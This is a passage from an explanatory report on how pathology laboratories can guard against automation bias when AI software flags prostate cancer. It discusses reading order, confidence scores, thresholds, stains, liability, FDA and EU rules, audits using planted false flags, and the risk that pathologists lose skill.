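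The effect was also much weaker for critical findings, those that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the AI's findings at once and 65% when they read first. They reported 76% and 65% of other flagged findings, respectively. Pathologists may treat a possible cancer more like a critical finding, in which case reading first would change less than the averages suggest.

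The radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's revised only 5% of those that conflicted with it. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on a disagreement than those who saw the AI's answers from the start. This reluctance to revise protects patients from the AI's false alarms but also leaves the radiologists' own mistakes uncorrected. It may depend on the task, since the specialists in the Dutch prostate study, who also read first, changed 16.5% of their grades.

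In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after answering written cases themselves. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026). Doctors without AI scored 75%, so most participants would again have done well to follow the AI. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, and the trial cannot show which order lets more errors through.

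On balance, experiments with lay people favour answering before seeing the AI's advice. These include Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles and three experiments cited by Fogliato and colleagues. In one of the three, people relied less on wrong advice if they had answered first. In another, answering first improved accuracy slightly. The third, which Fogliato and colleagues ran themselves, found no difference. Milder measures, such as showing the advice only on request or after a delay, have also reduced reliance, but people took longer to decide.

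### What reading first costs

Pathologists who complete an ordinary reading before seeing the AI's output lose most of the time it could save. The pathologists in Eloy and colleagues' study would have lost the 18 to 47 seconds they saved per slide and spent extra time on each disagreement with the AI.

Reading a case before consulting the AI added little time in the studies that measured it. Fogliato and colleagues' two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, although individual speeds varied so widely that this is weak evidence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, consulting the AI second took 57 seconds longer on cases of about 11 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure. One English hospital abandoned reading first because of the data entry and compulsory checks, but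 these were part of the study, and a laboratory could require less of both.

The more serious problem is that a hurried pathologist can make the first entry meaningless by glancing at a slide, entering "benign" and waiting for the software. Nothing in the proposal prevents this, and because later amendments carry no penalty, the pathologist loses nothing by guessing. The pathologist in Articulate Pro who recorded a benign diagnosis while expecting the software to flag the doubtful glands had at least looked at them. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six doctors departed from the procedure even though a member of the research team was present throughout. All six were among the 43 assigned to consult the AI second, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers.

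The pathologist's first entry can also influence the software. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis drifted towards the answers doctors had typed in, even though it was told to analyse the case first. This cannot happen with image software that never receives the pathologist's entry, but it might with a language model that drafts reports. If it did, the model's agreement would not be an independent second opinion.

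### Confidence scores

Pathologists could check more selectively if they knew which results the software was unsure of. The laryngeal software that Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues tested displays a confidence score for this purpose. For each slide, the model estimates a risk *r* for each of its four possible diagnoses, and a lower risk means a better fit. A standard formula called softmax converts the four risks into probabilities that add up to 1:

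pᵢ = e^(−rᵢ) / (e^(−r₁) + e^(−r₂) + e^(−r₃) + e^(−r₄))

The confidence score is the highest probability minus the second highest. If the model gives high-grade dysplasia 48% and carcinoma 41%, the score is 7%. If it gives carcinoma 85% and high-grade dysplasia 10%, the score is 75%. The viewer shows the score and labels it "high" or "low".

The confidence score measures the model's certainty, which can differ from its accuracy, but it was still informative. On slides with a high score, the pathologists' average agreement rose from a kappa of 0.73 without AI to 0.81 with it. On slides with a low score, it barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.53. A pathologist could therefore have set aside the low-confidence results with little loss of agreement.

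The less experienced pathologists seem not to have done this, even though everyone had received a written guide and a video tutorial. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence results, but did not test one. It would have appeared on all six of the carcinomas that the software missed. It would have helped much less against overdiagnosis, because two of the three reported false carcinoma labels had high scores. On those slides, the absence of an alert might even have made the label more convincing. If alerts were frequent, pathologists could also learn to close them without reading them.

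### Letting the software give more than one answer

Egevad and colleagues suggest that software should report its uncertainty, particularly about benign conditions too rare for it to learn well. They cite 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues on conformal prediction, a method that lets a tool return several possible diagnoses, or none, when the evidence does not support a single one.

The developer first chooses a tolerable error rate, say 10%. The software then analyses slides that have known diagnoses and were not used to train it, and the developer records the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis on each slide. With 99 such slides, the developer finds the highest probability that the correct diagnosis reached on at least 90 of them. If this is 40%, the software reports every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 40% on a new slide.

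| New slide | Benign | Suspicious | Cancer | What the software reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 5% | 92% | Cancer |
| B | 46% | 11% | 43% | Benign or cancer |
| C | 35% | 33% | 32% | No diagnosis |

An ordinary tool would label slides B and C benign. This one marks B as undecided and C as not fitting any category well, perhaps because of an artefact or an unusual tumour. Neither result can go straight into a report, so the pathologist has to examine both slides.

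The reported set will include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of slides on average, provided the new slides resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. A new scanner or stain can break that condition. The errors may also fall mostly on one kind of tissue, which developers can prevent by setting a separate cutoff for each diagnosis. If they allowed an error rate of 2% for benign tissue, the software would exclude "benign" on about 14 of the 700 benign slides in the earlier example, instead of flagging 35 as cancer. More results would then be undecided, and each of those slides would need a proper reading.

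The method resembles Adamson and Welch's third category for slides on which pathologists disagree, but it uses the model's probabilities instead of a panel's votes to identify uncertainty. It shares that scheme's limitation, since it still labels a typical but harmless GG1 tumour simply as cancer.

### Heatmaps and explanations

Casu (2026) argues in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* that pathologists will find it harder to accept a result passively if they can see what the model found. Casu, chief medical officer of a pathology software company, recommends heatmaps and visible ranges of uncertainty.

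Opening a model's heatmap can give a pathologist a second chance to notice a cancer that the model missed. Blilie and colleagues examined the heatmaps for cancerous slides that their model had called benign at the 0.50 cutoff. The heatmaps often highlighted the same glands that a pathologist had independently marked as suspicious.

Heatmaps help with only some false flags. If the heatmap shows that a tissue fold triggered the flag, the pathologist can dismiss it at once. But if it highlights a cluster of adenosis, the pathologist sees the small, crowded glands that make adenosis look like cancer to a person too. The heatmap shows where the evidence is but not whether the model has interpreted it correctly, and here it could make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

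Experiments give little reason to expect explanations to prevent errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap brought accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a meaningful improvement. When the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite a mammography study in which more explanation did not reduce radiologists' tendency to follow the AI.

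An overlay can also create false alarms. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, showed retinal scans to 30 optometrists. Their diagnoses matched the reference in 81% of responses without AI, 75% with an AI diagnosis, and 68% with an AI diagnosis plus a coloured overlay marking abnormal features. Yet they trusted the AI more when they had the overlay.

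In one case, the AI correctly classified an eye as normal, but its overlay coloured small areas as a membrane on the retina. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. On a closely matched scan without the overlay, 29 had said the eye was normal. Pathologists could be misled in a similar way if software classifies a prostate slide as benign overall but colours a few glands as Gleason pattern 3.

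The overlay did not make the optometrists more likely to copy the AI's wrong diagnoses, which they did in 58 of 90 responses without it and 53 of 90 with it. Carmichael and colleagues also chose an unusually large share of cases with wrong or ambiguous AI results. Each format used different scans, matched for diagnosis and difficulty, and imperfect matching could explain some of the gap.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations led clinicians to think for longer when they disagreed with the model, which may help to reduce overreliance. But it also cites research suggesting that explanations can make serious errors harder to notice by giving a false impression of rigour.

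The design of the display also affects the risk of missing a cancer. Paige's grading software can fade out tissue that it classifies as benign. This draws the eye to the suspicious areas but makes the rest of the slide harder to examine, so a pathologist checking for missed tumours should turn the feature off.

### A threshold for the task

Raising the software's cutoff for flagging a slide reduces the number of false flags that reach pathologists. If the software in the earlier example had a specificity of 99% instead of 95%, it would flag seven of the 700 benign slides instead of 35. If pathologists still skipped one check in five and recognised 90% of the false flags they checked, false diagnoses would fall from 9.8 to about two. The software would also miss more cancers, which pathologists would have to find themselves.

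Egevad and colleagues argue that the right balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on the software's purpose. A safety net for small tumours should favour sensitivity, while a tool that proposes the most likely diagnosis needs a more even balance. A laboratory should therefore not treat the flags from safety-net software as draft diagnoses.

A cutoff that suits one laboratory may not suit another. At Blilie and colleagues' lowest cutoff, the model flagged 19% of the benign slides from Norway, 29% of those from France and 48% of those from Switzerland. The French laboratory could have used a cutoff of 0.40 and still caught all 46 cancers, while flagging three benign slides instead of 19. That cutoff could be identified only because the diagnoses were already known, so a laboratory choosing one in advance would need its own test slides. Egevad and colleagues warn, however, that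 software trained on specialists' grades could become less accurate if general pathologists recalibrated it to match their own grades.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, suggests choosing the AI's cutoff to suit the reader, but does not test this. A sensitive setting could help readers who rarely report disease, and a more specific one would make sense where false positives are the main concern. For a laboratory worried about pathologists accepting AI flags without checking them, this would mean a higher cutoff for those most likely to do so, though singling them out could be awkward.

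Choosing the threshold is also one of the few safeguards that can reduce overdiagnosis in the strict sense. Software that ignores the smallest, most doubtful clusters will miss some harmless tumours, but also some dangerous ones, because nobody can reliably tell the two apart on the slide.

### Extra tests for cancers that the AI found first

A laboratory could require a stain or a second pathologist's review whenever a pathologist diagnoses cancer only after seeing the AI's result. This would cost little if the rule covered only those cases. In the Dutch prostate study, specialists changed their minds about whether cancer was present in only four of 283 entries, and staining all four would have cost about €100 at the CONFIDENT-B trial's prices.

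The rule works only if pathologists read each case before seeing the AI's results, because otherwise nobody knows whether the pathologist or the AI found the cancer. A laboratory that shows the AI's results from the start would have to order stains for every cancer, or every small one. In the final phase of Articulate Pro, 451 of 604 cases contained cancer, but pathologists ordered stains in only 126 cases, with or without cancer.

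Including grades in the rule also adds much more work. Articulate Pro's rule covered both and applied to 142 of 386 cases. It would have applied to 18 more if the researchers had not exempted disagreements between GG4 and GG5, which seldom affect immediate treatment.

A basal-cell stain can usually settle whether doubtful glands are cancer, but only a second reader can check the grade. On both questions, a human reader can correct the AI's errors only if the reader does not share them, a point made in the study of eye photographs. If the AI flags adenosis as cancer, two pathologists who make the same mistake will confirm the false diagnosis.

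The second reader's opinion is also more useful if they have not seen the AI's result. Browning and colleagues decided against withholding it, because pathologists normally ask a colleague a specific question about a specific area. Withholding everything would make the colleague review the case from the beginning. A compromise would be to show the colleague the area in question but not the software's answer or the first pathologist's.

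A second reading takes time that AI is supposed to save. One of the three English hospitals already had a second pathologist report every prostate biopsy. Its average turnaround was 134 hours without AI and 140 hours with it, while another hospital's fell by 30 hours with AI. Browning and colleagues think the double reporting may explain why the first hospital saw no improvement.

### Can AI safely reduce staining?

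Requiring more stains seems to conflict with research showing that AI can make many of them unnecessary. Blilie and colleagues calculated that their model could have avoided 44.4% of the stained slides in Norway, 42.0% in France and 20.7% in Switzerland without missing any of the 250 cancers. That sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of about 1% on similar slides. In a study by Eloy and colleagues, pathologists also asked for about 20% fewer stains when they used AI.

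These savings were calculated from old slides, without any pathologist using the model. The calculation assumes that a pathologist unsure enough to want a stain would skip it whenever the model gave a cancer probability below 1%. Blilie and colleagues expect pathologists with strong suspicions to order the stain anyway, so the real savings would probably be smaller.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Blilie and colleagues' model recommends a stain for every slide it flags. The stains it saves are on unflagged slides that also give the pathologist little reason to suspect cancer. In the CONFIDENT trials, by contrast, cases that pathologists called negative were stained and most cancer diagnoses were not. That approach protects against missed cancers, but Blilie and colleagues' approach protects better against false diagnoses of cancer. A laboratory that wants to save money on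 stains without increasing overdiagnosis should start by omitting them on slides the software has not flagged.

The fall in staining in Articulate Pro is harder to judge. It created little risk of overdiagnosis if pathologists mostly stopped staining tissue that they and the software both considered benign. The risk was greater if they stopped staining small areas that the software had flagged.

### Forced review of flagged areas

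Viewing software could prevent a pathologist from signing a report until every flagged area had been on the screen at a suitable magnification. This is the most direct safeguard against accepting an AI diagnosis without checking the tissue. In the earlier example, where pathologists skipped one check in five, it could cut false diagnoses by almost two-thirds if they judged each area properly.

The time needed to check the marks depends on how many the software makes. Paige's detection software marks one location on each suspicious slide, which takes seconds to open. The lymph-node software in CONFIDENT-B made about 123 marks per specimen. With that many, pathologists would probably start clicking through without looking, and the slide viewer would still record each mark as reviewed.

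Casu favours gentler prompts, such as labelling results "for review" instead of "confirmed" and asking for verification when the pathologist and software disagree. Casu writes that such changes can materially reduce uncritical acceptance, but cites no experiment that measured the reduction. A prompt triggered by disagreement would also not appear for pathologists who accept the AI's answer before forming their own.

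Forced review can increase overdiagnosis in the strict sense, because it makes pathologists look at every tiny tumour the software has flagged, including some they would otherwise have passed over. The table shows the likely effects of each safeguard on all three outcomes.

| Safeguard | False-positive diagnosis | Overgrading | Overdiagnosis in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading first | Should help if pathologists make fewer false-positive calls than the software | Should help if pathologists overgrade less than the software | Little effect, since pathologists can still add tiny tumours |
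| Low-confidence alerts | Help only when the false flag has a low score | Help only if the software also scores its grades | No effect on typical tumours |
| Conformal prediction | Can turn a false flag into an undecided result | Can report two possible grades | No effect on typical tumours |
| Heatmaps | Expose folds and artefacts, but may make mimics more convincing | Show which glands raised the grade | None |
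| Higher threshold for flags | Fewer false flags | Little effect without a separate cutoff for grades | Can reduce it, but also leaves some dangerous tumours unflagged |
| Basal-cell stain | Strong check, with occasional misleading results | None | None, since it confirms the tumour |
| Second reader | Helps unless both readers make the same mistake | Best available check | None if both recognise the tumour |
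| Forced review of flags | Helps if the pathologist really judges the tissue | Helps if it includes the areas that raised the grade | May increase it |

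## Responsibility, product rules, audit and training

Whether a laboratory adopts these safeguards depends partly on who will be blamed for an unchecked diagnosis. Egevad and colleagues argue that the pathologist should be blamed, even when the error began with the software. US and European product rules also rely on a person to catch the software's errors. But laws and product labels don't show whether a laboratory's pathologists look at the tissue, so the laboratory has to check this itself.

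### Who answers for the diagnosis

Egevad and colleagues base their case mainly on problems with the alternatives. If developers were responsible, international organisations would have to audit the accuracy of AI models carefully, which might slow development. Sharing responsibility between developers and users would be legally complex. Egevad and colleagues also think it unreasonable to hold engineers medically responsible for unexpected errors, especially when developers have set the software to favour sensitivity.

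That last point is persuasive for cancer flags, since a low cutoff is acceptable only if the pathologist reviews the flags. It is weaker for results that a pathologist cannot check, such as a ten-year risk of metastasis. Syrnioti and colleagues list liability for errors in such results as one of the major concerns about AI in pathology.

Egevad and colleagues also cite the Delphi poll as support, writing that the experts strongly backed the suggestion that pathologists "should be" legally responsible. The experts had rated a prediction that pathologists "will still be" responsible in 2030, which an expert could think likely but unfair. Fifteen of the 24 gave it the highest possible rating, but the ratings varied more than for any other regulatory or ethical statement that Berbís and colleagues highlight, and at least one expert must have disagreed. The panel also expected frequent legal disputes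 over who is liable for errors caused by AI. Specialists in informatics and digital pathology were less sure of this (mean rating 4.88 out of 7) than the other experts (6.06).

Holding pathologists legally responsible for a diagnosis gives them a reason to check the tissue, but it doesn't give them more time to do so. The hospital sets the caseload, and it may have bought the AI software to get through more cases. If the law holds only the pathologist responsible, the hospital has less reason to allow time for checking.

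The threat of a lawsuit is probably also weaker for false-positive diagnoses than for missed cancers. A man whose pathologist missed a tumour may become ill and ask why. But a man falsely diagnosed with GG1 may never learn of the mistake, and a man who has surgery for an overgraded tumour may believe that the operation saved his life.

### The fear of overruling the software

Pathologists may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. Courts generally judge negligence against customary practice, and *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that AI has no settled place in that practice yet.

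Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey and Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment suggest that some radiologists already feel this pressure, but neither study shows how a court would treat a pathologist who overruled an AI flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 *BMJ* opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation on grounds other than the AI having made it, and to record their reasons.

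A pathologist could explain overruling a false flag on a prostate biopsy in one line, such as "crowded glands, basal cells present on staining, benign". But if a laboratory asks for a reason only when a pathologist overrules the software, accepting a flag becomes quicker. Asking for a reason in both cases, at least for small tumours, would avoid this. Pathologists accepting a flag would also find it hard to honestly write "small infiltrating glands without basal cells" unless they had looked at the tissue.

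*Augmentation or erosion?* also suggests that legal uncertainty may lead doctors to order more tests, though it calls this prediction untested. That might not be bad in prostate pathology, where a basal-cell stain is cheap and a nervous pathologist who orders one to check a doubtful AI flag is less likely to report cancer that isn't there.

### What the US authorisations assume

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate for use by pathologists who have already read the slide. According to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)*, the software points to one suspicious location "after initial diagnostic review", and the pathologist then reviews that location further. According to the FDA text reproduced by Innolitics, the output "should not be used as the primary diagnosis" and pathologists should use the software only alongside their complete standard evaluation of the slide. A pathologist who opens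 the software's result first and signs it without examining the slide would be departing from these instructions.

The authorisation also covers only slides from one model of Philips scanner, viewed in Paige's own software. A laboratory that changes its scanner therefore can't assume that the error rates on which the authorisation was based still apply.

Later prostate tools also depend on a human diagnosis. Ibex's product is a second reader, and the FDA requires a qualified pathologist to have found cancer in the biopsy before ArteraAI Prostate is used. This second requirement could let an unchecked error spread. If a pathologist accepted a false flag from one program and the laboratory then sent the slide to ArteraAI, the second program could estimate the risk of metastasis for a man who has no cancer. That estimate would make the diagnosis look better supported, even though it was calculated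 on the assumption that he has cancer.

These instructions have limited force inside a laboratory because the FDA regulates devices and what companies claim for them, but not normally how a laboratory uses them. The instructions also set no standard for the initial review, so a five-second glance might satisfy them. They could still matter after an error, because a patient's lawyer could point out that the pathologist had ignored them.

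Professional guidance for US laboratories similarly recommends that a qualified pathologist oversee all clinical AI and that laboratories keep to each tool's intended use. It also notes that pathologists may come to trust a second-read tool as if it were the first read. It suggests using AI where it can add something rather than on clear-cut cancers, which would reduce the number of flags that pathologists need to check.

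### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, in its rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. Most AI medical devices fall into this category. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

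Awareness is a weak requirement because a company might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual, and instructions do not seem to have been enough for the less experienced pathologists in the larynx study. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, says awareness is difficult to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For a pathologist, the context includes the caseload, which the provider does not control.

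The Act has a much stronger safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The user of such a system generally may not act on a result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act does not require this for medical uses, including cancer diagnosis.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight rule by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. The rule will apply to systems already in use by then only if their makers significantly change the design, so the prostate tools now on sale in Europe could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which might include those used by some public hospitals.

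### An audit that a laboratory could run

Individual pathologists cannot easily notice that they are accepting too many false flags, because they see one case at a time and seldom learn which diagnoses were wrong. Hospitals have missed much larger problems for the same reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis prediction program that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

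Egevad and colleagues propose logging the whole diagnostic process, including whether the diagnosis came from the AI or the pathologist and whether the pathologist modified the AI's diagnosis. A useful log needs three entries for each slide: the pathologist's first diagnosis, the AI's result and the final report. The first entry exists only if the pathologist reads the slide before seeing the AI's result. A reviewer could then sort the slides like this:

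| First diagnosis | AI result | Final report | What the reviewer should find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Cancer | Cancer | Whether the AI found a real tumour or caused a false positive |
| Benign | Cancer | Benign | Whether the pathologist was right to overrule the flag |
| GG1 | GG2 | GG2 | Whether a colleague who has seen neither grade also finds pattern 4 |
| Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Whether both made the same mistake, by checking a random sample |

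The laboratory can also calculate its override rate from the log. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a rate near zero could mean uncritical acceptance, an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate could come from pathologists who are tired of false alarms and reject flags without looking at them.

#### How many cases it takes

A laboratory that wants to know whether false positives have risen has to compare two periods, for instance before and after it began showing the AI's results from the start. Let *p*₁ be the share of wrong results in the first period and *p*₂ the share in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs roughly this many observations in each period:

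n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the earlier example, pathologists who checked every flag and recognised 90% of the false ones reported 294 real cancers and 3.5 false ones per 1,000 slides, so about 1.2% of the cancers they reported were false. When they skipped one check in five, the share rose to 3.2%. With these two rates, the formula gives about 840 slides reported as cancer in each period. Colleagues would have to re-read all of them without seeing the original report or the AI's result, and would expect to find about ten false diagnoses from the first period and 27 from the second.

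Re-reading both sets would take about 120 hours, at the roughly four minutes that pathologists in Eloy and colleagues' study took for a slide with cancer. The laboratory should also mix in some benign slides, because reviewers who know that every slide was reported as cancer will expect to see cancer. A smaller audit could cover only GG1 tumours and the cancers that pathologists added after seeing a flag, where most of the false positives are likely to be.

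Auditors can track the GG1 rate without re-reading cases, but they need far more cases than a re-reading audit does. Detecting a rise from 11% to 13% of biopsy cases would require about 4,100 cases in each period, nearly seven times as many as the three English hospitals in Articulate Pro contributed to each phase it compared. A rise could also have a cause unrelated to the AI, such as a change in which men the urologists choose to biopsy.

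#### Planting known errors

The most efficient audit method is to plant false cancer flags. A coordinator takes an archived benign slide with a settled diagnosis, gives it a fictitious case number and a false flag, and adds it to the day's work. The coordinator withdraws the case before any report leaves the laboratory.

Every planted slide tests whether pathologists check the tissue, because it carries a false flag, which most ordinary slides do not. In the earlier example, pathologists turn 10% of false flags into diagnoses if they check all of them and 28% if they skip one check in five. About 70 planted flags in each period would be enough to detect that increase.

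| What the laboratory measures | Change it wants to detect | Number needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| False flags that become diagnoses, using planted errors | 10% to 28% | About 70 planted flags |
| Reported cancers that blinded re-reading finds to be false | 1.2% to 3.2% | About 840 slides reported as cancer |
| Cases reported as GG1 | 11% to 13% | About 4,100 cases |

All three numbers hold only if the observations are independent. Slides from the same patient tend to share errors, and one careless pathologist could account for many of the accepted flags, so a real audit would need more observations.

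A laboratory can also choose planted slides that help distinguish skipped checks from mistaken ones. A pathologist who reports an obvious tissue fold as cancer almost certainly didn't look, but one who reports adenosis as cancer could have skipped the check or made a mistake. If pathologists report many folds as cancer, the laboratory would need to allow more time or require them to open flagged areas. It would need training or more stains if they make the error only with adenosis.

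Pathologists should know about the planted cases and agree to them in advance. They would probably check more carefully as a result, which would benefit patients. The audit would then underestimate how often they had skipped checks before. The laboratory should also keep the results out of disciplinary files. If it uses the same log to improve its work and to assign blame, pathologists may protect themselves by agreeing with the software.

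### What training can do

Courses on AI mostly teach how the software works and where it fails. *The Most Important AI Skill?* (Chatzistamou, July 2026) recommends that pathologists routinely ask how an algorithm was trained, which patients its developers left out, whether anyone has validated it in a similar laboratory and what its known failures are. In one of its examples, software correctly finds cancer in a lymph node, but the surgeon then calls to say that the node came from the wrong part of the body, a mistake no one could have found from the image alone.

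This knowledge should help a pathologist judge a doubtful result, but it may not stop a hurried pathologist from accepting one without thinking. In the trial of chatbot advice described earlier, planted errors misled doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, information about the algorithm made no significant difference.

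Pathologists who have studied many examples of the conditions that software most often mistakes for cancer, such as adenosis and atrophy, should recognise more false flags, provided they check the tissue. This training could use planted errors, showing each pathologist which false flags they had accepted and letting them look at the tissue again.

The European Union's AI Act originally required companies and users to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The 2026 EU regulation reduced this to a duty to take measures that help staff develop that understanding, partly because the stricter rule burdened small businesses.

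### Whether unaided skill declines

Pathologists can overrule the software only if they can still diagnose without it. Syrnioti and colleagues warn that if AI handles simple and common cases, pathologists may become less familiar with them, and new pathologists may never learn to work alone. The Delphi experts reached no consensus on whether AI would erode pathologists' skills.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after.

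The fall is large and remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI throughout, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of it. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just become less attentive when the AI was off. Pathologists may be less vulnerable, since a slide stays still and they can return to it. But they could also be more vulnerable, because they can let the software do nearly all the searching, while a colonoscopist using AI still has to guide the camera through the whole bowel.

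The most important skill for avoiding overdiagnosis is recognising benign tissue that resembles cancer. In the earlier example, if pathologists still skipped one check in five but recognised only 70% of the false flags they checked, instead of 90%, false diagnoses would rise from 9.8 to 15.4 per 1,000 slides. Software that removes negative slides from the workload could cause this decline in skill, because pathologists learn from those slides how varied normal tissue can be.

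Chatzistamou recommends that trainees examine cases on their own before they see the algorithm's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that departments regularly test experienced doctors without AI, but cautions that nobody yet knows how often to do this or how large a change such tests could detect. The CONFIDENT-P trial, which alternated periods with and without AI, is a practical model for pathology laboratories. A laboratory that switched the software off for two weeks every few months could test unaided skill on current cases and keep comparing its GG1 rate with and without AI. To avoid missing cancers in those weeks, it could run the software after the pathologist had drafted the report.
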